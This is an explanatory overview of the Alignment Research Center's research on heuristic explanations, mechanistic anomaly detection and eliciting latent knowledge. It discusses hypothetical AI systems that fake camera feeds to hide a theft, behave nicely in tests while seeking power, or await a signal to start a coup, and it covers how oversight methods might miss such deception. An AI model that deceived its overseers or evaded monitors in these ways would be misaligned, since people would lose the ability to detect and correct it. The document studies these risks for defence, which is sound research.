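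An average-case guarantee implies very little about a trained network, since random weights would almost never do what trained weights do. For example, the pattern in the AND/OR circuit that always outputs TRUE arises by chance in about one in 8 million random circuits. An estimator that ignored the pattern and returned 0.5 for all such circuits would have a squared error of 0.25 on each of them, but this would add only 0.25/8,000,000 to the average. If the average variance is also about 0.25, the estimator stays within the limit until the budget reaches about 8 million runs. In general, an estimator can ignore a pattern that arises with probability 2^-k and still stay within the average-case limit until the budget is around 2^k runs.

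The two versions come closer together as the budget grows. Suppose c is the code of a randomly chosen program that has to stop after a million steps, and there is no advice. Every program has some chance of being chosen, so an estimator that matches sampling at every budget must eventually be right about all of them. ARC thinks such an estimator would have to search for structure systematically. Conversely, an estimator that worked for every program when given advice would settle the worst case for all architectures, because any network can be written as a program only slightly longer than its list of parameters.

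In the worst case, one also has to decide whether G should be able to check its advice. Suppose a network has k bits of parameters, each of the 2^k settings gives an unrelated random function, and someone picks the setting whose average output is furthest from one half. That average will be about √(1.4k) times as far from one half as is typical for such functions. With 1,000 bits, guessing one half therefore gives a squared error about 1,400 times larger than usual. The larger error results entirely from the choice of setting, so nothing in the function's structure explains it.

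ARC lets the advice π state that the parameters are unlucky, and G can use that claim without checking it. If G had to check every claim, ARC would allow it |θ| times as long, which roughly makes up for the selection in this example but would be far too slow for a real network. Using unchecked advice comes close to letting π contain the answer. ARC says π should include randomness that the selection process produced and leave out randomness that arose by accident. G cannot distinguish the two from the parameters alone, which is one reason ARC wants access to the training process.

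ARC's idea for reducing the worst case to the average case is to use a compressed form of the network as its explanation. Any structure in θ that misleads the estimator should also allow a shorter description of θ. For the AND/OR circuit, this description would consist of 22 choices and the rule for deriving the other 23 from them. The estimator would check that the short form quickly reproduces the circuit, then apply a method that works for random cases to the short form. ARC hopes that a description nobody can compress further will contain nothing misleading.

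ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes another form of the idea, in which the advice specifies a structured distribution of weights and the network's actual weights look like a typical draw from it. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. A network could begin by applying a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights, and the explanation might then have to compress the result instead of the weights. Winer describes this part of the programme as half-baked and says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

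### From matching to outperforming

ARC wants mechanistic estimators to do much better than sampling on trained networks. It reasons that an estimator that never does worse than sampling should do much better on networks with a lot of structure, and that trained networks have a lot of it.

A mechanistic estimator can use structure to reduce the number of cases it checks, while sampling gains nothing from structure. On the ten-bit circuit, sampling still has a typical error of 0.0005 after a million runs, while the mechanistic estimate is exact after 1,024. The mechanistic estimator also benefits from the rule that π can't depend on the budget. An explanation that is good enough for a million runs is also available when there is time for only a hundred, although G may not be able to use all of it in that time.

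Christiano now conjectures that, for all problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster with additional computation than estimates from the best empirical method. This is a stronger conjecture than the MSP, but it is compatible with a small advantage at a particular budget, such as the factor of four above.

But an estimator can match sampling in every case without ever beating it, as sampling itself does. ARC's inference therefore depends on requiring the estimator to be mechanistic, and an estimator that ARC would accept as mechanistic might still make poor use of the structure in its advice.

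The constant C could also cancel the gain. If C is 1,000, an estimator can satisfy the principle while taking 1,000 times as long as sampling, and the speedup from exploiting structure must outweigh that factor before the estimator has any advantage. For the networks with a trained second layer, ARC says that its algorithm, once complete, may be so complicated that it is slower than sampling in practice, though it might also be faster because typical networks are easier than the worst ones.

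Trained networks may also contain too much detail that follows no pattern. Christiano wants explanations to capture all of a model's learned structure, but he thinks its behaviour also has an exponential amount of unstructured detail, which algorithms should resolve more finely as they get more computation. This detail need not be a problem, because a very large number of small irregularities will average out. It would matter, though, if a network's errors depended on 50,000 equally likely cases with no pattern among them. With a budget of 25,000 runs, even a complete explanation of everything else would then reduce the squared error only by a factor of about four.

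The success with random networks doesn't test the inference, since those networks have no learned structure. Their width gives the estimates an advantage by making most relations between units weak enough to ignore. Training can remove this advantage, because some high-order cumulants may then matter too much to leave out. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover random networks but not partly trained ones.

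At present, learned structure makes ARC's estimates worse, just as the structure in the 0.49 circuit makes the naive estimate less accurate than sampling with more than 2,500 runs. Advice is supposed to reverse this. ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a method for updating the advice after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder than the base case.

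A convincing test would show that, on a trained network, the estimator does worse than sampling when it has no advice and much better than sampling when it does. Its advantage should also grow as training adds structure. AlgZoo's 432-parameter network would be a natural candidate, but ARC has no adequate estimate for it. Winer writes that good toy examples of structure turned into advice would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them "will be a huge red flag".

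## Must an explanation know as much as the model knows?

An estimate that matches sampling is about as accurate as a measurement, but for some important questions the available measurements are misleading. ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and an AI predicts what they will show over the next hour if the security system follows a given plan. In the simplest version, a computer goes through many plans and picks one for which the AI predicts the diamond will stay on camera.

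Some of these plans keep the diamond in the vault, while others let a thief take it as the cameras show a fake picture. A search based only on the predicted pictures cannot distinguish between them. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* points out that the predictor "knows" facts that don't appear on screen but would change our opinion of the plan, such as that someone tampered with a camera.

ARC's early work on latent knowledge aimed to solve this by training the AI to report such facts. But *Prizes for ELK proposals* reports that for every training strategy ARC had considered, it could describe a case where the model would give clearly bad answers despite knowing better. A heuristic explanation might reveal the tampering without relying on the model's honesty, but only if it includes what the model knows about tampering.

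For example, suppose a plan contains two steps that look harmless to people. One opens a hatch that a thief will use, and the other sends a signal that freezes the camera's picture. The AI takes both effects into account and predicts that the diamond will stay on camera. An explanation may include both effects, one of them or neither:

| Effects in the explanation | What follows from the explanation | How the plan looks |
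|---|---|---|
| Theft and frozen picture | The diamond leaves, but the camera still shows it | Bad |
| Theft only | The camera shows an empty vault, contrary to the AI's prediction | Suspicious |
| Frozen picture only | The diamond stays, but the picture no longer depends on it | Suspicious |
| Neither | The diamond stays and the camera shows it | Normal |

An incomplete explanation can therefore still alert us to a problem, because it may fail to account for the AI's prediction. The dangerous case is the last one, where the explanation accounts for the prediction perfectly but for the wrong reason. This is a real risk if the AI understands hatches and signals much better than whoever or whatever produced the explanation.

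The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an explanation to capture everything the model knows and uses to produce the behaviour in question. In a footnote to ARC's 2026 overview, Mike Winer calls an overseer with this property "epistemically competitive". In his view, every fact the model learns in training should also go into the advice. The estimated probability of a catastrophe would then be right even if the model's plan relied on science that no human knows, such as the fact that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. The same would apply to rules of thumb, such as which moves suit a certain position in Go.

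Winer thinks the advice has to come from watching the training process. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a finished network were scrambled like this, extracting its knowledge would be hopeless.

### Universality and epistemic dominance

The requirement is older than ARC. Around 2018 and 2019, Christiano was studying ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. He wanted the supervising system to be better informed than the system it supervised. *Towards formalizing universality* attempts to define this property.

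The definition needs a way to say what a computation believes. If the computation answers questions, one can ask it. Otherwise, one can assume it is pursuing a goal and work out which beliefs would make its choices sensible. For example, a chess program's moves show which positions it believes are winning. Or one can look at how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for some number but would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, one can say it knows the number is prime.

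These methods can give different answers, and Christiano requires the overseer to be better informed than the computation under every reasonable one. He has no precise definition of "reasonable", but the intuition is that the method must not do the hard thinking itself.

It would be too much to ask that the overseer's estimate of every quantity be more accurate, since even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. Christiano instead takes the point of view of an onlooker. Write E¹[X] for the overseer's estimate of a quantity X, E²[X] for the estimate ascribed to the computation, and E for the onlooker's own expectation. The overseer dominates the computation if

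E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of estimates. This means that the onlooker trusts the overseer's estimate whatever else she learns about the two sets. Suppose the overseer gives a 90% chance that the diamond is still in the vault, while the belief ascribed to the predictor is 5%. An onlooker who hears both numbers should answer 90%. That is reasonable only if she thinks the overseer has already taken into account whatever led the predictor to 5%.

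The overseer "epistemically dominates" a computation if it dominates it under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano therefore lets the overseer depend on the computation, and ideally it is only slightly more powerful than the computation. In one version, the overseer trains together with a neural network and shares its weights and activations. ARC's later plan to build explanations during training is similar.

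This requirement is demanding. Suppose a computation searches for a simple program that labels a set of photographs correctly, then runs that program on a new photograph. Even if nobody understands the program, its success on the first set is a reason to trust what it implies about the new photograph, so the overseer has to know those implications too.

It's harder still if the program predicts events in a room by simulating every atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, a reasonable method might say that the program has beliefs about them, although its code represents only atoms. The overseer would need to find a hypothesis that connects atoms to people and check it against other facts. The vault is a similar case, because a predictor that represents light and matter in its own way may have no separate variable for "diamond".

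Dominance depends on who the onlooker is. If Alice judges a debate, Christiano cannot regard the debate as better informed than every computation unless he thinks Alice knows everything he knows. The definition requires only that the onlooker not expect a computation to trick the overseer, so a computation could still do so. Christiano thinks this should be enough, because people worry about AI when they have an argument that something bad will happen, and dominance would rebut that argument. He hoped for a better definition based on justified belief, but noted that philosophers had worked on very similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes.

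A related proposal, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, came out of work with Christiano at OpenAI. It aims to produce the answers a person would give after learning from all of the model's training data. Like universality, it concerns how a supervisor can come to know what the model knows, but neither proposal addresses matching the accuracy of random sampling.

### Looking for the reason behind a picture

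In 2022 ARC began trying to identify hidden facts by finding the reason for regularities in a model's predictions. *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates the idea with a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. If gliders cause certain sensor readings to occur together, an explanation of the correlation has to involve gliders, even if nobody has told the algorithm what a glider is. ARC hoped that explaining why a predictor's pictures keep showing a diamond would similarly identify the fact that the diamond is in the vault.

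An explanation must be specific enough to distinguish between different reasons for the same prediction. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. The explanation must separate predictions based on how light reflects off a real face from those based on somebody making the camera show a picture. In the simplest case, a single neuron would represent the model's belief that a person is there, and including this neuron in the explanation could distinguish the two cases. ARC doesn't expect to find such a neuron, but argues that the task is similar however the model stores the belief.

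This is the basis of mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output that looks normal but does not have the usual cause. ARC's plan for the vault has roughly these steps:

1. Collect cases where the diamond appeared on camera and there is good reason to believe it was safe.
2. Find an explanation, based on the model's weights and the distribution of inputs, of why the model predicts the diamond's appearance in these cases.
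3. For a new plan that also leads the model to predict a diamond on camera, look for a part of the explanation that is enough to account for the trusted cases but not for the new prediction.
4. If there is such a part, treat the plan as an anomaly and investigate it with a slower method that people trust, such as an extensive human evaluation.

The third step is necessary because an explanation may cover too much. Suppose a circuit outputs "diamond on camera" if A or B is true, where A means a diamond is in front of the camera and B means a screen is showing a picture of one. In a thousand trusted cases, A is true and B is false. Under the new plan, A is false and B is true. The explanation "A or B is true" accounts for all 1,001 outputs, but the narrower explanation "A is true" accounts for only the thousand trusted ones, so the detector flags the plan.

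In practice, narrow explanations may cause false alarms. If the diamond was always in daylight in the trusted cases, an explanation that mentions daylight will fail at night even if nothing is wrong. The more partial explanations the detector tries, the more false alarms it will raise. The method therefore needs a rule for which partial explanations count, and ARC doesn't have one. A researcher at ARC who replied to Matolcsi's criticisms listed false alarms among the objections that worried him most.

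A reader raised a different difficulty, using the example of a new cancer drug. If the drug works, the patient will be healthy for a new reason, so a detector that requires the usual reason would reject the cure. But she should still look healthy on camera for the usual reason, which is that she is healthy. The detector must therefore allow a new reason for her health while rejecting any new reason for her healthy appearance on camera. Christiano had a possible strategy for such cases but was less confident in it than in working on the simpler problem first.

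### When can a model be said to know?

Another reader objected that the approach makes knowledge a matter of definition. If "the model knows that someone tampered with the camera" just means that a suitable explanation of its prediction includes the tampering, no evidence could count against the method. Christiano replied that the method depends on the substantive claim that if every small explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted cases also applies to the new case, then the model doesn't know that anything unusual is happening.

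A counterexample would be a case where the model does know, but every such explanation still applies. Readers suggested that a model might have an alien concept that works like "the diamond stays where it is" in all the trusted cases but fails when a clever thief arrives. Christiano doubted that anyone could turn this into a concrete example. He conceded that the claim was hard to test without a formal definition of an explanation, so neither side can settle it yet.

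He also looked for evidence in computations whose mechanisms people understand. One way to test whether a number n is prime is to check whether xⁿ leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n. Prime numbers pass for every x, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number can therefore pass either because it is prime or by coincidence.

A small addition to the test distinguishes them. 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves a remainder of 1. If n is prime, a number's square can leave a remainder of 1 only if the number itself leaves 1 or n − 1, so 561 is not prime. Christiano knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same output and no efficient algorithm can distinguish them, but he had no general argument that such an algorithm always exists.

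If such a case existed, the vault problem would be worse than it looks. ARC points out that even perfect labels for past plans would not help train a system to report whether people are safe. In a sense, the model would contain no knowledge that it was tampering with the cameras, so there would be none to extract.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected significant progress within six months on formalizing explanations and on checking whether a given prediction results from one. According to ARC's 2026 overview, nobody has yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Winer writes that he can't begin to say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

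A precise version would need to define what an explanation is, when it accounts for a single prediction, and which of its parts to test. ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it works on why models perform well at all. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he still believes that explanations will let us train models on the causes of what we observe, but he thinks finding explanations will probably be the main bottleneck.

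### Tools, people and goals

Matolcsi doubts that "as much as the model knows" is a clear standard. He worries that the phrase treats the AI too much like a person. For the small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, he thinks it is meaningless to ask what they understand. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

His next objection concerns behaviour that depends on things outside the network. Suppose an AI answers arithmetic questions by typing them into a calculator. It types the right expression 98% of the time, and the calculator is right 99.9% of the time, so about 97.9% of the AI's answers are right. The weights may explain the 98%, but not why the calculator works. An AI that searches the web or talks to people depends on things far more complicated than a calculator, and no analysis of its weights could cover the whole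 internet or human nature.

While Matolcsi was at ARC, its answer was that the explanation needs only as much information about these things as the model has. He objects that this makes it unclear what the explanation explains. The AI's real success rate depends on the calculator, whatever the AI believes about it. If the explanation can use only the AI's beliefs, it seems to explain why the AI expects to succeed, which is not what ARC wants to know.

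Matolcsi also objects to what he calls teleological explanations, which explain an outcome by somebody's goal and competence. For example, we expect food in the shops because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, even if we have no idea where the food comes from. In a world full of people and AI systems, many events may have no other short explanation. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains the picture equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes the picture. If the AI hires people or builds another AI to guard the vault, the same problem applies to them. He never learned how much ARC would allow explanations to rely on goals.

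In 2026 someone at ARC posted a long reply to these objections, almost certainly Christiano, since the author mentions being back at ARC. He writes that ARC wants to explain the AI's actual success, so the explanation must include facts about the world, such as the fact that the calculator is accurate. ARC would learn these facts from data with the flexible methods of ordinary machine learning, then use them to deduce the network's behaviour. These facts are empirical regularities, which a model learns by observation and cannot derive from its own computation.

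This gives "as much as the model knows" a more definite meaning, without requiring anyone to decide what the network believes. A network learns because training reduces its loss, so Christiano argues that anyone who knew everything about the environment that helps to predict the loss would know at least as much about the environment as the network could have learned.

This account fits the calculator well but is harder to apply to people. Predicting how someone will react to an AI's messages may take a learned model as opaque as the AI itself. A deployed AI can also read about a new way to fool cameras after training, and the explanation would have to include that information too. Christiano says this part of the programme has received less attention than explaining pure computation, though he feels good about it.

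He largely agrees with Matolcsi about delegation. If an AI builds another AI, people won't know whether the new one is trustworthy, but neither will the first AI. ARC does not promise that an aligned AI will align its successors, but would try to help that AI as it helps human researchers. This is consistent with requiring an explanation to capture only what the model knows, so an explanation can meet the standard without predicting what the second AI will do.

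The reply doesn't limit explanations that appeal to goals. In 2022 Christiano said that a heuristic argument cannot just assert that a predictor works, but has to show which activations are correlated and how they produce the predictions. This requirement rules out "it is very competent" as an explanation of the network itself, but it doesn't help with the guards the AI hires, because nobody has their weights. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond in detail.

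### Does matching sampling guarantee this knowledge?

An estimator can match sampling without containing the information the model has. Suppose one security system keeps the diamond in the vault, and on camera, in 990 of 1,000 cases. Another does so in only 940 and fakes the picture in 50 more. The diamond appears on camera 99% of the time with both systems, so an estimator could get this probability exactly right for each without showing the difference between them.

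If the vault were a simulation and a program could check whether the diamond was there, we could apply the same estimator directly to that question. The estimator would have to match sampling there too, and sampling would soon reveal the gap between 99% and 94%. No such program exists for a real vault. The matching sampling principle applies only to formally defined quantities, and ARC introduced the vault example because "the diamond is safe" has no formal definition.

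An explanation that captures all the knowledge encoded in a model may still give a worse estimate than sampling. A chess program may encode which moves are good but not how often it wins. To the extent that AlgZoo's 432-parameter network encodes any knowledge, that knowledge doesn't include how often its input numbers interfere with one another, so an explanation limited to it would not predict the network's accuracy.

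ARC hopes that the same advice will satisfy both requirements. Christiano now imagines a single explanation good enough to answer typical questions about a network, though a question that takes n bits to specify may need about n bits of further advice. If Winer is right that this explanation would come to include each fact as the network learns it, researchers could also use the explanation to estimate what would happen if somebody checked the vault.

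Christiano suggests asking such questions instead of asking about the model's goals. The estimator would never report that a chess program isn't trying to win, but it would estimate a lower chance of winning in games where the program isn't trying. One could also ask for the probability that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated an incident. Christiano expects this probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover is so well hidden that an investigation would find nothing. Another question is what people would find if they shut down every AI and carried out a large investigation at the most revealing moment. He thinks reliable answers to these questions would achieve most of what ARC wants. But they would still be "far from bulletproof", and for deceptions that no investigation would uncover, ARC would have to return to its unfinished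 work on the causes behind what we observe.

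## Which structure may an explanation leave out?

An explanation about as large as the network cannot record what the network does on every input, so it must omit most of it. Whether it can safely omit a detail depends on where that detail came from. Some detail is accidental, some reflects the outside world, and some is there because training selected it.

### Detail that follows no pattern

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) standard example of accidental detail is a circuit that takes 100 random bits, ignores 90 of them, and outputs 1 for about 502 of the 1,024 settings of the other ten. The explanation identifies the ten bits that matter, but ARC does not want it to include the average output of 0.49, because chance alone accounts for that number once those bits are known.

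Leaving out the average saves little space. Naming ten of the 100 input bits takes about 44 bits, and writing down "502" takes another ten. But 502 is only one of the averages someone might want. They might also want the average when the first of the ten bits is 1, or when the third is 0 and the eighth is 1. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such averages, since each of the ten bits can be set to 0, set to 1 or left free. Given which ten bits matter, an estimator can compute any of these averages by running the circuit on the relevant settings.

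How well it does depends on how many settings it has time to run. With 512 runs, it tests half of the settings and counts each of the others as one half. Each untested setting is then off by one half in one direction or the other, which is a squared error of 0.25. These errors are independent, so their squares add up, and averaging over 1,024 settings divides the total by 1,024²:

512 × 0.25 / 1,024² ≈ 0.00012.

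That is a quarter of the 0.00049 expected from 512 random samples.

The estimator therefore uses its computing budget to account for the detail that the explanation leaves out. In 2026 Christiano described this as a family of estimators G_m(X | π), one for each budget m. If X is a random quantity, such as the average output of a network with random weights, the explanation π can be empty and the estimate improves as m grows. If X concerns a trained network, π describes what the network has learned, and a larger m still accounts for more of the remaining unstructured detail.

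In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reader suggested starting with small models and dropping unnecessarily fine detail while moving to larger ones. Christiano replied that ARC doesn't expect to ever drop fine detail, only to use more computation for larger models.

Some accidental details are too small to need any computation. The Alignment Research Center notes that the three conditions in the catastrophe detector example are independent only up to small random variation. If the input has 100 random bits, about 1.3 trillion inputs should meet all three conditions. Chance would typically change that number by about a million, which changes the probability by less than one part in a million.

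Counting untested cases as one half does more harm when some cases matter much more than others. If a generator feeds the circuit and produces one of the 1,024 settings half of the time, leaving that setting untested causes an error of 0.25 by itself. The explanation can leave out what the circuit does on that setting, but it should include the fact that the setting is common, so that the estimator tests it first.

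### Facts about the data

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama". An explanation of GPT-2 has to take the pairing of these names as given, because it is an empirical regularity whose causes are not in the network. Those causes include the 2008 election, the political conditions that led to it, and so on back to the Big Bang.

Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, feared that the project was most likely to fail on this question. If some regularities need no explanation, somebody has to decide which ones. "The model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to" is also a regularity observed in tests. An explanation that took this as given would be useless, because it would fit a deceptive model as well as an honest one.

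An explanation can also include too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But a search that favours such connections may end up rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This could take far more computation than training did, and the search might run out of compute before it reached anything related to deception.

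In 2022 ARC conjectured that finding an explanation should take roughly no more computation than finding and running the model. The limit includes running the model because some structure appears only when the model runs. For example, the rules of the game of life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation of a correlation between cells may involve a pattern of 250 cells. Such a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it often arises by chance, in which case a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find it.

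A limit on an explanation's total capacity doesn't determine how to allocate it. Matolcsi calls this the problem of capacity allocation. While he was at ARC, the plan was to avoid drawing a line between what needs explaining and what doesn't. A loss function would reward explanations for covering important things, and the search would find the easiest and most important parts first. With luck, it would explain everything that could hide deception before it ran out of capacity.

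For this to work, "Obama follows Barack" would have to be almost an axiom in the language of explanations. The language would also have to make it easy to break down "the AI behaves nicely in tests" into "the AI wants power" and "behaving nicely in tests helps it get power". Matolcsi knew of no good plan for building such a language and doubted it was possible.

He considered explaining only the model's thinking and leaving out its knowledge of the world, but the two are probably hard to separate. Some of that knowledge also matters for safety. For example, estimating how often a model will see its signal to start a coup may require knowing what the model expects to see after deployment. Even the model's thinking may be full of quirks that the model cannot explain, as human psychology is.

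He also considered starting from a catastrophe detector. A weaker, trusted model might recognise catastrophic actions reliably if it had a long time to think, though it would be too slow to check every action. ARC could treat this detector and the stronger model as one system and ask why the system so rarely reports a catastrophe. Ideally, it could then trace the answer back to the relevant parts of the stronger model and ignore the rest, but nobody at ARC had a method for doing this.

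In the discussion that followed, a defender of the plan pointed out that ordinary training solves a similar problem. A network memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" and finds something general behind "apples fall" and "pears fall" because doing both lowers the loss. Nobody tells it which to do in each case. If an explanation were learned in the same way, it would treat as axioms only what the network treats as axioms. Deception wouldn't be one of them, because a model that deceives on purpose has a reason for it.

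Matolcsi agreed that training finds a productive model of the world, but argued that it has no particular tendency to expose scheming. An explanation of a scheme need not improve the model's performance or simplify the account, so the search would need another incentive to find it. The search would also have to avoid putting effort into everything else that doesn't affect performance.

Another idea was to replace unknown data with a generator that turns random bits into realistic text, so that all questions about the inputs would become questions about a computation. But the generator has to be trained on real text, so its weights would contain the link between "Barack" and "Obama", and the explanation would have to deal with it there. An ARC researcher who had hoped to postpone the issue came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it.

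### Explaining everything computational

In his 2026 reply, Christiano draws the line Matolcsi had asked for between what an explanation may leave out and what it must include. He says ARC used to imagine that even some logical facts, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns", would count as empirical regularities. This scared him, because if the value of a queen needs no explanation, "the model tells the truth" might not need one either.

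ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, losing its queen might make a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent. An estimator should be able to derive this from the programs and the rules of chess, more accurately than by playing out games. Explanations rely on empirical regularities only when the inputs come from an unknown distribution.

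ARC would learn facts about such inputs from data and take them as given, so nobody would have to look for a theory behind what the apples and the Moon do. The learning process might find gravity, but only if this improved its predictions enough to be worth the effort. The question of allocation remains, but only for deciding which facts about the data to learn.

Christiano wants to derive how well the model performs from a huge collection of simple facts about the data, which correspond very roughly to a subset of the model's parameters. "Obama follows Barack", for example, corresponds to a tiny set of them. Treating "the model M always behaves nicely when asked" as a fact about the data would require a hypothesis such as "somebody draws the inputs at random and replaces any on which M would misbehave". He considers this hypothesis about as complicated as M itself and doesn't think any reasonable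 learning method would adopt it.

Sometimes simpler facts can't explain the data. If the data consists of pairs x and f(x) for a random function f, the only possible account is a list of the pairs. Christiano thinks a model has to do interesting internal work, such as planning or drawing inferences, before it can be misaligned. The behaviour of such a model should follow from its machinery and a smaller set of facts.

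One can learn about the data from examples without going back to sampling the network. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer considers an input x that follows a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose, for example, that the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network outputs 1 if x is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise. The correct average output is then 0.00135.

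Running the network on 1,000 examples and averaging the outputs gives a typical error of 0.0012, almost as large as the answer. Using the examples only to estimate the mean of x, and then calculating how much of the bell curve lies above 3, reduces the typical error to 0.00014. Both errors shrink at the same rate as the number of examples grows, but averaging the outputs would need about 69 times as many examples to match the second method's accuracy.

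The gain depends on x following a bell curve. Suppose one input in a thousand comes from another source and always equals 4. The true average is about 0.00235, but the mean of x hardly moves, so the estimate stays near 0.00135. Winer says ARC would need some prior assumption about the form of the distribution, and that ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

The 2026 reply settles one part of Matolcsi's objection. If ARC fails to explain a network that sorts lists or plays chess, it can no longer call the unexplained part an empirical regularity. The reply also makes it harder to assume good behaviour. "Assistants in the training data are polite" may be a simple fact about the data, but any conclusion about what the model will do still has to come from the weights.

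The preference for simple facts is less reliable. The hypothesis about replaced inputs is complicated if it has to include a full description of M, but the estimator already has M's weights. If facts about the data may refer to those weights, the hypothesis can be stated in one line. ARC would have to rule out such references or measure simplicity as if the weights were unavailable.

ARC's reason for trusting samples of the outside world may also be weaker than it looks. The reason is that no training process shaped the outside world to deceive us. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, where somebody plants misleading examples. That exception could be large if the data includes text written by other AI systems, because training shaped those systems too.

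Christiano thinks ARC could test this part of the plan fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Separating facts from machinery is plausible, but nobody has yet tried it on a real model.

### Luck that somebody selected

The ten-bit example changes if the circuit was selected for its outputs. Suppose somebody generates a million random circuits of this kind and keeps the one that outputs 1 most often. It will output 1 for about 590 of the 1,024 settings, an average of 0.576. The outputs have no more pattern than before, but an estimator that tests 512 settings and assumes the rest average 0.5 now has an expected squared error of about 0.0015, three times that of 512 random samples.

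The explanation can fix this by including how the circuit was found. Given that the circuit was chosen from a million candidates because it outputs 1 most often, the estimator can return 0.576 without running it. The typical error is about 0.004, and sampling would need roughly 16,000 runs to be as accurate.

A random circuit can also reach 590 by accident, about once in 1.5 million attempts. An explanation may leave out such an accident because it happens so rarely that it adds almost nothing to the estimator's average error. But if somebody searches for such a circuit, the same deviation occurs every time.

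Training a network is also a search, so the explanation has to include any lucky coincidences that training selected. ARC is willing to let the estimator use them without verification because it hopes to guarantee that the whole method is accurate on average over the randomness of training, and that guarantee would cover these coincidences too.

### When high-order cumulants matter

An estimator that ignores high-order cumulants relies on the same kind of luck. Take three units in a layer, each a weighted sum of n independent units in the layer before. Their third-order cumulant is

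κ(y₁, y₂, y₃) = Σⱼ W₁ⱼ W₂ⱼ W₃ⱼ κ(xⱼ, xⱼ, xⱼ).

In a random network each weight is about 1/√n in size, so the product of three is about 1/n^(3/2). The sum has n such terms with random signs. They mostly cancel, so the total is only about √n times as large as one term, or about 1/n times the third-order cumulant of an old unit.

The same calculation for k different units gives about 1/n^((k−1)/2). At a width of n = 256, covariances are about 1/16 of an old unit's variance, third-order cumulants are about 1/256 of the old unit's, and fourth-order cumulants are about 1/4,096. Higher-order cumulants matter less and are also harder to calculate.

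Training can break this pattern without changing the size of any weight. Choose the weights of the first two units at random, then choose the signs of the third unit's weights so that W₁ⱼW₂ⱼW₃ⱼ is always positive. The terms no longer cancel:

| Weights into the three units (width 256) | Third-order cumulant, relative to an old unit's |
|---|---|
| Random | About 1/256 |
| Same sizes, but signs chosen so that every term is positive | About 1/16 |
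| All three units copy the same old unit | 1 |

With the chosen signs, every pair of units still looks like a pair in a random network, so an algorithm that tracks only means and covariances would not detect the difference.

Small omissions can also add up. A layer of 256 units contains about 2.8 million groups of three. If an estimator leaves out a small contribution of the same size from each group, the total error is typically about 1,700 times one contribution when the signs are independent, and 2.8 million times when they all agree. Training adjusts all the weights towards the same goal, so there is no reason to expect the signs to be independent.

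This is why Winer wants the pieces that an estimator works with to be unable to coordinate. Their contributions are fixed numbers in a finished network, so he means that learning one contribution would give a clever gambler with limited computing power no reason to change her guess about another.

He gives an example of facts that are connected in this sense: whether the complexity classes P and NP differ, and whether EXP and NEXP differ. Both are unsolved problems in computer science whose answers are already fixed, but an expert who learned one answer might well revise her opinion about the other. If the estimator leaves out a connection of this kind between the parts, an explanation has to mention it.

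The algorithm of Wu and colleagues can run on any weights, but its guarantee holds only on average over random weights, as the width goes to infinity. On a trained network, it would still return a number, with no sign that it had left out something important. ARC suspects that the advice will have to specify which high-order relations to track.

In an extreme case, a layer has 100 units with values of 1 or −1. The product of 20 of them is always 1, although any 19 of those 20 are independent. Every cumulant that involves between two and 19 different units of the group is 0, but the cumulant of all 20 is 1. If a later part of the network outputs the product of the 20, an estimator that uses cumulants only up to order 19 predicts an average of 0, while the true average is 1. There are about 5 × 10^20 possible groups of 20 to search, but 69 bits of advice are enough to identify the right one.

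ARC's unfinished method for networks with a trained second layer approximates the network by a polynomial and receives the coefficients as advice, arranged in multidimensional tables. Each cumulant is then an infinite sum of terms, each formed by combining copies of these tables. The method does not cut off cumulants at a fixed order.

A term can be large only if every table in its calculation can magnify its input substantially. The algorithm can therefore stop calculating a term as soon as it reaches a table that can't do this. It drops the term because it has found that the term is small in this network, not because such terms are small in most networks. It would still need to make sure that the dropped terms don't add up to something large. In November 2025 ARC was still looking for an efficient way to calculate the sum.

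### Sophistication

ARC has no formal rule for separating structure from noise, but Winer suggests starting from sophistication, a concept that builds on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), measures how short a program can be and still print x. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, while a string of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits. But the only structure in the coin flips is that they are random.

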